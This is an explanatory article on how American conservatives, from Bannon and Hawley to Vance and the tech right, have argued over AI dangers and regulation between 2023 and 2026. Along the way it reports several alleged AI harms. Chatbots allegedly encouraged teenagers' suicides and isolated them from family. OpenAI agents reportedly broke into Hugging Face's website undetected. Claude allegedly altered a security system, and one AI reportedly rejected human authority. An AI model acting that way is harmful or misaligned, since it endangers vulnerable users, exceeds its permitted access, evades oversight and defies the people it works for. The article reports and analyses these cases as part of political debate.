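# Conservative and populist-right arguments about the dangers of AI

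## Who on the right warns about AI, and what do they fear?

Since 2023, a growing number of American conservatives have argued that artificial intelligence, if its makers are left unchecked, will harm children, degrade human dignity, put people out of work, give a few companies too much power and weaken the nation. They include senators, state governors, broadcasters, Christian writers and think tanks. Many of them support President Donald Trump but often oppose him on AI. According to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), the prevailing view inside the White House in May 2026 was that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light and getting rid of most state AI laws. Other conservatives, many of them technology investors, share that view and helped turn it into policy.

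The quarrel is unusually open because the subject is so new. ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that introduced the technology to the general public, came out only in November 2022. Nicastro (2026) observes in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, an article in The American Conservative, that politicians and voters are still making up their minds about AI, whereas everyone's position on abortion or taxes is predictable. The quarrel also matters more than most disputes within the right because conservatives have held the presidency during a critical period for the technology.

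### One death, three frames

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the problem. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that specifies what the problem is, who caused it, why it is wrong and what to do about it. The same facts can fit several frames.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had started using ChatGPT for homework, died by suicide in April 2025. His family sued OpenAI that August. Arshad (2025) reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that they allege the chatbot continued a harmful conversation for months, helped him write a suicide note and kept him from reaching out to family and friends.

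The family's lawyers say OpenAI's chatbot is a faulty product that the company rushed to market to make money. Tech Policy Press' *Reckless Race for AI Market Share Forces Dangerous Products on Millions* makes the same argument and blames design choices that OpenAI made to keep users engaged. Both treat OpenAI as a careless manufacturer, so the natural remedy is damages and a safer design.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* that the most dangerous frontier of AI is "your child's bedroom". He argues that AI intrudes on the family and that the law should back up parents. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have written the GUARD Act, which would require strict age checks and keep minors away from certain AI systems.

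Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, sees the case as a step towards uncontrolled AI. He told The Guardian he was alarmed that the chatbot behaved in a way its makers never intended. He called the case "the seed of a problem that would grow catastrophic" if such systems became smarter. Better age checks would not address that problem, and if Soares is right, the remedy is to stop companies from building much smarter systems.

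Soares belongs to the AI safety community, the researchers, funders and campaigners whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Two of the community's terms now appear in conservative speeches. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. Nobody can measure that chance, and estimates vary enormously. In September 2026 a senior researcher at the AI company Anthropic put it at roughly 10 percent within a decade, while Soares expects extinction if anyone builds superintelligence. Many conservatives adopt the child frame without believing that AI could cause such a catastrophe.

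### Two fights over policy

Most of the practical disputes on the right are about who may make the rules and when the government may examine a new system.

Preemption is federal action that overrides or blocks state laws. Congress can do this by statute. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said that the order focused on "excessive and onerous" laws and that the administration would not go after every state, according to Beecher Local's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails* (2025). A company that sells one product in fifty states has good reason to prefer a single rule. The worry is that Congress will block the states' rules and then fail to write its own, leaving no rule in place.

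In pre-release testing, the government examines a powerful AI model before the public can use it. In the mild form, officials look for dangers and tell the developer what they found, while in the strict form, the developer needs their permission to go ahead. Sacks has explained a 30-day review period for advanced models, concerned particularly with cyber risks, in Fox's *David Sacks warns overregulation could cost us the AI race to China*. But Axios found in May 2026 that even the officials who support testing had backed away from the idea that government should approve models.

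### Four groups

Populists set ordinary people against a powerful elite, which in this argument is Silicon Valley. Their best-known voice is Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term, who has warned listeners of his "War Room" podcast for more than a year that AI could devastate employment. Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies signed the letter, reported by Axios, that urged the president to vet AI models before release. Populists also want to protect jobs and rebuild manufacturing, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Hawley wants the law to require the owners of data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, to supply their own power, protect household electricity rates and safeguard local water. Populists sometimes reuse the language of older political fights. At a debate in Dallas in September 2026, the anti-AI writer Joe Allen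 called a data centre an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" (Smith, 2026, *AI loses a Dallas debate*).

National conservatives put nation, religion and family above free markets, and meet at the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon). Their objection to AI is more philosophical. They see in the industry a strain of transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human nature. "There is no such thing as a transhuman conservatism," the organiser Rachel Bovard said in the 2025 conference's opening speech, according to Brad Littlejohn's *The right's looming war over AI* in WORLD. Senator Josh Hawley told the same conference that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", according to his office's *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5* (2025). National conservatives' policy demands are harder to define than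 those of populists, but roughly, they want elected government rather than the market to decide what the technology is for.

Family and religious conservatives start with AI's effects on the household, and they press for limits on what chatbots may do with minors and for more power for parents. Their main policy organisation on technology is the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that researches marriage and child-rearing. Its scholar Michael Toscano shared a NatCon panel on the family with Clare Morell, another campaigner for children's safety online. Toscano drew on the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote in 1944 of a "double movement" in which market forces turn people into instruments and society then mobilises to defend itself. Toscano wants the administration to include both sides and create places within government where they can negotiate, a much milder position than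 Bannon's. Littlejohn, a Christian ethicist, insists that one can denounce a company's business model or ideology without denouncing the technology.

The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials allied with Trump who want rapid AI development under few rules. Sacks founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and was still advising Trump in November 2026, after leaving his post as "AI czar". Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture firm a16z. Gage (2026) writes in *The AI factions* that this group believes AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established big companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws. Andreessen made the moral case for this view in a 2023 manifesto, writing that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

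Sacks also argues that the alarm about AI is the problem. "AI has become the new climate change," he said in a June 2026 interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He meant a predicted catastrophe that justifies government intervention on very little evidence. The comparison is effective with a conservative audience because it groups worried populists with environmentalists. In the same interview, though, he described Anthropic's model Mythos as being at the level of a cyber weapon and said he was open to acting on evidence of a real problem.

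### Where the groups overlap

Populists, national conservatives and family conservatives all oppose the tech accelerationists. In January 2026, Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, who covers the White House for The Daily Signal, counted four coalitions competing for Trump's attention and said that three were united against the accelerationists (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). Individuals move easily between the groups. Hawley is a populist on electricity bills and a national conservative on transhumanism, and he sounds like a family-policy advocate when he talks about Adam Raine.

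Nearly everyone on the right, including the tech right, shares some common ground on AI. *America First AI Agenda* (2025), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, tried to define it. The institute's experts want faster permits for power plants and data centres, American-made chips and a lead over China, all of which Sacks could support. They also want age verification for chatbots, disclosure of the values that companies build into their models, and protection for workers, and they warn that a future led by transhumanists could erode human dignity. They reject both "onerous regulations" and "blind optimism". But the document says little about which aim should give way when two conflict, and these conflicts are what the groups fight about. For example, a state law on chatbots for teenagers protects children but also adds a rule for companies competing with China.

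Some people on the optimists' side also worry about AI. Dean Ball, lead author of the White House's AI Action Plan, warned on Toscano's panel that "a tiny error could send us down a deeply wrong path".

### Five arguments

The case that conservative critics make against unchecked AI has five parts.

1. Children and families: companies build chatbots to hold a young person's attention, and the results include sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and a rival to parents and friends.
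2. Human dignity: people have a worth that does not depend on how clever or productive they are, and an industry drawn to transhumanism neither understands that nor respects it.
3. Workers: AI will take or cheapen the jobs of ordinary Americans, while the gains go to the owners of the machines.
4. Distrust of technology elites: a few unelected executives, whom many conservatives already accuse of political bias, are gaining power over the whole society and answer to nobody for it.
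5. Sovereignty: Americans must govern this technology themselves, and must not surrender that power to China, to global corporations or to the machines.

Sovereignty is the only one of these arguments that the tech right also uses. If the threat is China, the argument favours building faster. Blaze Media, a right-wing outlet, describes an "AI war" that is both material, with disputes over things like water for data centres, and spiritual. Some of these critics mean their religious language literally. When the pope asked people to take the ethical and spiritual weight of AI seriously, Andreessen replied with a mocking meme, which Chronicles' *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* treated as evidence of contempt.

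### Tendencies, and the politicians between them

These groups are loose tendencies with no formal membership. "The coalition lines are not clean," as a writer in The American Conservative puts it. Observers disagree on how many groups there are. Mitchell counted four coalitions, while Nicastro counts three camps: skeptics, techno-optimists and a moderate majority. According to INODS UNVEIL's *保守系オピニオン誌が分析した「AIで三つに分裂した右派」*, a Japanese summary of Nicastro's article, the moderates include most Republican officeholders. They favour growth and dislike regulation, but will accept a small concession such as making data centres pay for their own electricity.

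The Alliance for a Better Future, which Littlejohn advises, is hard to label. Nicastro calls it a socially conservative AI policy group, but Gage lists it as a pro-AI group allied with the election network that Andreessen helps to fund. One of them may be mistaken, or the group may want both protections for children and industry-friendly senators.

Republican officials are divided over the dangers of AI. After Trump dismissed those dangers as a "hoax" in September 2026, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news network MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said the dangers were not a hoax, and Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana worried about AI systems that "no longer work for us". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, defended Trump,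 saying he had only denied that everyone would be dead in ten years.

Hawley, Senator Ron Johnson and Representatives Chip Roy and Thomas Massie had been among the loudest Republican opponents of a ban on state AI laws, but all four were silent when Trump signed the December 2025 order, according to Beecher Local. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee named her bill the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act and says it would codify Trump's agenda. The bill goes well beyond the four pages the White House had released, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026).

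## How did concern about AI spread on the right from 2023 to 2026?

Republicans began quarreling openly over AI in 2025. Before that, most of the right's warnings about AI came from Steve Bannon's podcast and one Senate subcommittee, which focused on rather different dangers.

### 2023: a podcast and a subcommittee

Joe Allen had covered transhumanism for Bannon's "War Room" since 2021. In August 2023 he published *Dark Aeon*, a book on transhumanism and AI with a foreword by Bannon. Allen treats the hope for superhuman machines as a rival religion. Engineers promise an end to death and a mind greater than any human's, and he thinks this puts a machine where God should be. The book is cultural criticism with little to offer legislators, but it gave Bannon a way of talking about AI that went well beyond the right's usual complaints about censorship and monopoly by technology companies. He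 was still talking about AI that way two years later.

A much larger conservative audience heard about the danger from Elon Musk. In April 2023 he told Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, that AI could destroy civilisation, and complained that its makers were training it to be politically correct. Conservatives have often conflated the two complaints since then, although a chatbot with left-wing opinions and a machine that escapes human control are separate problems.

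Josh Hawley turned to AI after years of attacking Facebook and Google. In May 2023, he was the senior Republican on the Senate subcommittee that questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and he asked at the hearing whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. In September, he and the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, published a one-page framework for a law. Companies building the most capable general-purpose models would need a licence from an independent oversight body. People harmed by AI could sue, and companies could not invoke Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The framework also called for export controls aimed at China, disclosure rules and safeguards for children.

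The licence was in effect the strict form of pre-release testing. A large group of Trump's allies did not ask for anything like it until nearly three years later.

### 2024: the party sides with the investors

Congress did not enact the framework, and the Republican Party moved toward less regulation of AI. In October 2023, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. In the AI passage of their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal this "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", but they mentioned no danger from AI itself.

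Technology investors were joining Trump at the same time. David Sacks hosted a fundraiser for him in San Francisco in June. Musk endorsed him in July, and Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz followed within days, giving AI policy as one of their reasons. Trump also picked JD Vance, a senator who had worked in venture capital, as his running mate. At a Senate hearing that month, Vance said he worried that when the heads of big AI companies warned of terrible dangers and asked for regulation, the resulting rules would favour those companies. He has held that suspicion more consistently than any other view he has expressed about AI. Bannon was in federal prison from July to October for defying a congressional subpoena, so the best-known critic of AI on the right was off the air for much of the campaign.

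Trump's view was less settled than the platform's. In February 2024 he had told Fox Business that AI was maybe the most dangerous thing out there. But after the election he made Sacks his lead official on AI, and revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

### 2025: the first open fights

Vance became the new administration's main speaker on AI. In February 2025 he told a summit of leaders and technology executives in Paris that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press. In March he told the American Dynamism conference, which Andreessen's firm organises, that "we shouldn't be afraid of artificial intelligence" and that Americans should seek to dominate productive new technologies. He also responded to a journalist who had written that the Paris speech showed a tension between the "techno-optimists" and the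 populists in Trump's coalition. Vance claimed to belong to both camps and argued that their interests need not conflict.

Within a few months the two camps were fighting over a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which House Republicans had put into Trump's budget bill. Salon reported in June that opposition was building among Trump's supporters. Bannon had told his listeners that AI would be the most radical transformation in human history, that "the most irresponsible people" were in charge of it, and that they wanted money, power and eternal life for themselves. "It must be stopped," he said. He called the leading AI executives the "four horsemen of the apocalypse", though Allen told Salon that he did not think Bannon meant this literally. Bannon also called transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit, and Allen thought he meant that much more literally than Allen himself would.

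Bannon had another motive, because he was competing with Musk for influence over Trump. He had called on the president to nationalise SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and Salon suggested that his attacks on AI might be part of the same struggle. The rivalry may explain some of the venom, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Bannon was still campaigning against AI more than a year after Musk left the administration.

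The fight over state AI laws brought in Republicans who had no particular interest in transhumanism. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia objected to the ban only after she had voted for the bill that contained it. "This moratorium is not what President Trump ran on," she told Salon, calling it a "poison pill". Hawley and Marsha Blackburn opposed it in the Senate, which removed it from the bill in July. Greene objected to Washington overruling the states, and a politician can do that without having a view on whether AI is dangerous. This helps to explain why opposition to the ban was so much broader than the audience for *Dark Aeon*.

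### NatCon, September 2025

By the time national conservatives met in Washington on 2 September 2025, AI had become one of their main subjects. Hawley and the organiser Rachel Bovard attacked transhumanism from the stage. The most awkward moment came at the end of the first afternoon, during a panel called "The Need for Heroism". One panellist was Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, spy agencies and businesses. He had just argued that the founders of technology companies were as heroic as America's Founding Fathers.

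Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, took the microphone. Earlier that day, on a panel about AI and the American soul, he had called for a holy war against AI developers. According to *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025), a report reproduced by the Institute for Family Studies, he now told Sankar that the AI industry "shares virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism". He described the industry as mostly "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists" who wanted mass unemployment. Sankar was an odd target, since he had come to praise the Founders and his company's best-known customer is the American military. Miller was really asking everyone else in the room to stop treating technology executives as allies.

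The other speakers disagreed about how bad AI was. Some accepted that it would stay and might do some good if society harnessed it, while at least one spoke of "civilizational suicide". Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies proposed that conservatives learn from labour unions, which have long dealt with new machines. This was an unusual proposal at a conference of the right, and a sign that AI was pulling people away from their usual positions. In closing remarks that drew applause, Bannon granted that AI could have "tremendous upsides", but said the country was looking into a "bottomless pit" and that he did not want people in Silicon Valley making decisions for the American people.

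None of this changed the administration's policy, although Dean Ball, who had recently left the White House, shared some of the worry. In October Bannon signed a public statement against building superintelligence. In November Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called federal preemption of state AI laws a subsidy to Big Tech. Trump still signed his order against those laws in December.

### Vance changes his tone

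Vice President Vance took up the argument in 2026. In May, the same month that Bannon and other allies urged Trump to vet models before release, Vance praised new weapons programmes in a speech to Air Force Academy graduates and told them to use modern technology. But he also quoted Pope Leo XIV's warning "not to outsource the most important moral decisions to digital technology", and said he wanted to endorse it, according to The Daily Signal's *Vance Echoes Pope Leo's Message on AI in AF Commencement Address*. He told the graduates that humans must make life-and-death decisions.

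This still differed considerably from the position of Hawley, who was by then writing about AI as a question of who rules. Tony's Kansas City's *Show-Me Senator Hawley Fighting AI* (2026) excerpts a June essay in which Hawley called AI "a tool that can be used for good or for ill". He said the country could not leave the choice to "the venture capitalists and the engineers in Palo Alto". Bannon talks about AI as something close to a demonic force. Hawley's view is easier to turn into a bill because a tool can have an owner whom a court can hold responsible.

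Vance's language then moved closer to Bannon's. *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (Lotz, 2026), published on 2 September, reports his comments on a Christian podcast. When the host, Bryce Crawford, asked him about the end times, Vance said he did not know whether they had come, but that he would be "not shocked if the Antichrist was walking among us". He then said he felt "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around the AI companies, and gave the example of a burial ceremony for a retired AI model. He also called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic".

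Lotz thinks Vance may have had in mind a mock funeral in 2025 for Claude 3 Sonnet, an old Anthropic model. If so, the example is weak evidence about AI companies, because fans of the model held the funeral. Vance also proposed no policy in these remarks. He was objecting to how people treat these systems, as companions or as something to mourn. That objection did not conflict with what he had said in Paris about regulation.

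### September 2026: "hoax"

In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went undetected while they worked together. Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach on 11 September. *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026), from the left-wing news site Common Dreams, included praise for the inquiry and a complaint that it was "only a start".

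That weekend Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a 3,800-word essay promising to rein in development of the most advanced systems so that researchers could study the dangers. His two main reasons were AI's growing ability to improve itself and the Hugging Face breach, according to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026). He also asked for laws to make developers more transparent and encourage outside audits. His rivals Altman and Musk quickly endorsed him.

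Trump answered in a series of social media posts on Monday 14 September. He called the fear of extinction a "hoax" and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also told Americans not to "kill the Golden Goose", meaning data centres. Roytburg (2026) notes in *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* that Trump had already said communities that resist data centres would likely end up "backwards and poor".

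Trump said that China would be the main winner if America slowed down, and that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". If both claims are true, new rules that slowed America would help China and add little protection, because a competent president could already step in when something went wrong. But a president who thinks the danger is a hoax has little reason to step in. The power would also pass to his successor, whom conservatives might trust much less.

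Vance objected on different grounds, calling the companies' appeal for regulation a "Trojan horse" and saying Americans "should not be scared" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). The charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it and uses them to keep out competitors. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that only the largest labs can afford the safety teams, lawyers and compliance staff that such rules would require. The worry is reasonable, but OpenAI had asked for requirements based on what a model can do, which would presumably spare a small company with a weak model until it approached the leaders. The danger could also be real even if the companies would profit from regulation.

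### Bannon and Sanders in Washington

The day after Trump's posts, Bannon appeared in Washington on the same stage as Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, organised the event, called the "Pro-Human Assembly". Two parents whose children had killed themselves described the children's conversations with chatbots, the actress Ashley Judd spoke about bias against women, and the institute's own experts discussed automated weapons and superintelligence.

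Sanders spoke first and said that AI could escape human control "with potentially catastrophic consequences", that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, and that Trump's ignorance of the subject was embarrassing. Bannon followed, and Shepard and Birnbaum report that he praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk". He acknowledged that they had "a quite different opinion of the president", but they largely agreed about the AI companies. Bannon said that the executives wanted to "socialize all the risk", with public bailouts if necessary, and keep the profits. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, quotes him as saying that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore".

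Sanders and Bannon disagreed about what to do. Sanders wanted legislation and planned to introduce a ban on superintelligence the following week. Bannon wanted Trump to act by executive order, because he thought a law would take too long to write. One reason he gave was the "bottomless pit abyss of the downside", which was similar to a phrase he had used at NatCon. They disagreed even more about China. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology altogether before turning to rules at home. A government would probably struggle to do both, since a treaty needs Beijing's cooperation and a technology blockade would make that less likely.

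The title of Spokane Public Radio's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026) fairly describes Bannon's view of the danger, but he was closer to Trump on the remedy than it suggests. Bannon and Trump both wanted the president to control AI, and Bannon complained that Trump was not doing so.

### Republicans answer the president

House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress might "potentially" need to impose guardrails, but that it would take time. He ruled out a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose the race". The same day, he defended Trump by saying that the election was 49 days away and that "a catastrophe is created, the media gets spun up".

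Other Republicans were blunter. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota described Trump's view as "the least popular position in America", according to Raw Story's summary of the MS NOW report on Republican dissent. Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina said he did not see the concerns as a hoax, and Representative Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said that lawmakers should not be "cavalier". Hawley and Representative Nick Langworthy of New York argued that Congress had a legitimate role in regulating AI. Most of the lawmakers agreed that the party should not adopt Trump's view, but they struggled to say what its position should be. Hawley did have a proposal. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that, on the day of the Washington meeting, he and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

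Cramer's remark suggests that electoral worry was part of this, and candidates had particular reason to worry. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, wanted to "slow down development of AI" so that the government could catch up. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, used Trump's posts against Rogers anyway, saying that Rogers would put the president's wishes ahead of the voters'. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) contrasts Rogers with Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate in Texas. Paxton campaigned for limits on what chatbots may do with minors and took no position on the larger dangers the companies had described. Paxton's position was safer for a Republican because it addressed a fear parents already had and did not require him to contradict Trump.

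Vance tried to hold both positions. In mid-September, within days of telling Americans not to be scared, he compared AI to Frankenstein. CBN's *AI Tells Future Self It Doesn't Need to Be Subservient to Humans* (2026), from a Christian broadcaster, presented this as a warning and paired it with a story about an AI system that rejected human authority. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, was much more cynical, calling it a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump. The two readings are partly compatible, since a politician can be uneasy about a technology and also notice that the unease is popular. But Vance made the comparison without changing his opposition to slowing AI down, which counts against him.

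Trump, meanwhile, invoked a more familiar enemy, telling the United Nations on 22 September that America would lead in "super intelligence" and that globalists would never control it. Clark (2026) reported the speech for the conservative site RedState in *Trump: Globalists Will Never Control 'Super Intelligence'*. Trump used the term for AI in general, much more loosely than safety researchers do.

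Some of the most influential conservative broadcasters defended the AI industry. By the end of September, as data centres became an issue in the midterm elections, the Fox News hosts Greg Gutfeld, Jesse Watters, Laura Ingraham and Will Cain were pushing back against conservative anger over AI. Tesfaye (2026) interpreted this as an effort to calm the network's own side in *Fox News tries to cool conservative anger over AI*, an article in the left-leaning magazine Salon. If she is right, the hosts believed that many of their viewers already shared the anger. Conservatives who followed both Fox and "War Room" could also hear opposite accounts of the same technology.

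On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue" AI agents and promised a bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks their agents carry out. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described him as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Two days later Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) relayed a Politico report that his "populist push" was exposing a schism among Republicans. His position had changed less than almost anyone's. The 2023 framework already included the right to sue, and the Hugging Face breach had given him an example to support it.

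### After the midterms

Republicans lost control of Congress in November. Vance at first blamed the war with Iran. On 1 December he gave a longer explanation at Samford, a Baptist-affiliated university in Alabama, saying that voters had seen too many Republicans as "indifferent to their struggles". ABC News' *Vance's midterm postmortem* (2026) notes that he was considering a run for president. The speech dealt mainly with wealth inequality, healthcare and the party's duty to workers, and he made AI part of that argument.

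Vance's main complaint was about the people who make AI. "With the possible exception of Elon Musk," he said, the creators of almost every powerful model are "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) has the fullest account of the passage. Vance said that unless these people were accountable to the public, they would build their worldview into every answer. He accepted that fears about jobs and foreign rivals were valid, but thought they distracted from a more basic question about the machines: "who do they answer to?" He said the robot that people feared would take their job in the future was already trying to take away their freedom of speech.

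His evidence was thin. He said that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had recently rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, which compares press coverage of the speech, found that news outlets repeated the story without further detail. Even if the story is accurate, one odd piece of programming would not show that developers are filtering what Americans may know. It also would not establish whether AI models lean to the left, which researchers can test.

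The speech still marked a change. In Paris, Vance had presented regulation as the threat to AI, and in September he had dismissed the companies' request for rules as a trick. At Samford, according to reports that Semblen collected, he warned that AI could "turn us into wage slaves in our own country" and asked for a federal law to protect free speech in the age of AI. Without it, he said, the next Democratic president would preside over the worst censorship in American history. Democrats would take control of Congress in January.

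## Why do conservatives put children and families first?

Republicans could not agree in September 2026 on whether AI was dangerous, but five months earlier they had agreed that some chatbots were bad for children. On 30 April the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22-0 for Hawley's GUARD Act, as Roll Call reported. Ted Cruz of Texas, a member of the committee, had championed the ban on state AI laws that Hawley helped to defeat. The argument for protecting children can unite Republicans who otherwise disagree about AI because conservatives already accept most of its steps.

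### The argument

Brad Littlejohn, Clare Morell and Emma Waters, a Heritage Foundation researcher, laid out the reasoning in *Stop Hacking Humans*, published in The New Atlantis a week after Trump's second inauguration. They start from the textbook economic assumption that buyers can judge what is good for them. A nine-year-old who eats M&Ms for breakfast judges badly, but the harm is small and they would leave him alone. Addictive products are different because they overwhelm the buyer's judgement and leave him to suffer the consequences later. The law has therefore banned or restricted such products, especially for children, who cannot make rational choices about them.

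Parents normally make choices for their children. Conservatives who make this argument worry that a company can now reach a child through a phone without going through the parent. A chatbot goes further than a website because it can respond to the child's complaints about a parent, privately and at any hour.

The third step is that the state already supports parents. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld a New York law against selling sexual magazines to minors, partly because parents are entitled to the support of laws that help them raise their children. Shops must check a customer's age before selling addictive goods, but The New Atlantis essay complains that most websites have only had to show a button saying "I am over 18". By the same reasoning, the law should limit what a chatbot may offer a 14-year-old, as it already does for what a shop may sell.

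That conclusion follows only if companion chatbots are more like alcohol than like M&Ms. The essay's evidence on this point concerns smartphones, social media and pornography. It cites, for example, a 2023 study in which middle school students who checked social media often showed different brain development over time. But the researchers only observed the students, so the checking may not have caused the difference. The authors had very little evidence about chatbots in January 2025, and most of the cases that made the argument famous came later.

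### The family as a whole

Two days after the essay appeared, the same writers and two colleagues published a statement with a much larger claim. *A Future for the Family* (Toscano, Morell and colleagues, 2025) warned that new technology threatens to "make the family functionally and biologically unnecessary". The biological threat is artificial reproduction. The family also loses its functions if the market provides food, screens occupy the children and software provides companionship, and people then have fewer practical reasons to form a family or stay in one. The statement calls for a "re-functionalized household", one that again does useful work.

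Their ten principles cover far more than AI, which they mention by name only once, to oppose "AI sexual companions". They want to make screens less central to the classroom and oppose software built for compulsive use. They support a right to repair one's own devices, fewer restrictions on producing things at home, and technology that makes workers more skilled instead of replacing them. They also want crewed spaceflight and the rewilding of parts of the American West. Few of these principles are close to being bills. The essay in The New Atlantis is more specific. It proposes reforming Section 230 so that internet platforms face the same product liability as other industries, and requiring age checks and parental consent for addictive content.

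The signatories included Kevin Roberts, the president of the Heritage Foundation, the national conservative Yoram Hazony and Governor Spencer Cox of Utah. They did not intend to break with the technology industry. The Institute for Family Studies said in its announcement, *A New Pro-Family Tech Agenda for the Right* (2025), that families and technologists had elected Trump together and must now govern together. It also cited a 2024 Ipsos survey in which 70 percent of American parents called raising a child amid today's technology "overwhelming".

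Littlejohn (2025), in *The family and technology*, explained that conservatives had rarely questioned the screen itself before. They had spent decades attacking what appeared on it, from unwholesome television in the 1980s to "woke" influencers in the 2010s. The change matters a great deal for chatbots. A chatbot that never says anything obscene will satisfy someone who objects only to content, but people who object to the medium itself will still not want a 13-year-old to have a machine for a best friend.

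The larger claim is harder to defend. Littlejohn acknowledges that cars, household appliances and the contraceptive pill disrupted family life long before AI did. Families changed but survived, so "unnecessary" looks too strong. He could answer that companion chatbots, unlike those inventions, offer a substitute for affection. The biological half of the claim has less support on the right. The essay criticises in vitro fertilisation but concedes that most Americans want it to be legal, and Trump has promised to make it cheaper. A parent can support Hawley's bill without accepting either half of the claim.

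### Meta's rules, the lawsuits and the hearing

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistakes and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Hawley opened an investigation the day after the Reuters report was published.

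The document is the strongest evidence in the debate because nobody disputes that Meta's staff wrote it, but it does not show how often Meta's chatbots talked to children this way.

The lawsuits are much more contested. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that the company had designed its chatbot to hook him and that the chatbot drew him into sexual conversations that contributed to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, but at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, according to the technology news site AlgeriaTech, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

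OpenAI denied responsibility for the death of Adam Raine. It told the court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. His family says the chatbot helped him plan his death. Both accounts could be true, and a court would then have to decide what a company owes to a user who ignores or gets around its warnings.

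Other families have similar stories. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Juliana, a Colorado girl, started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. We can't tell from this sequence of events what would have happened without the chatbots.

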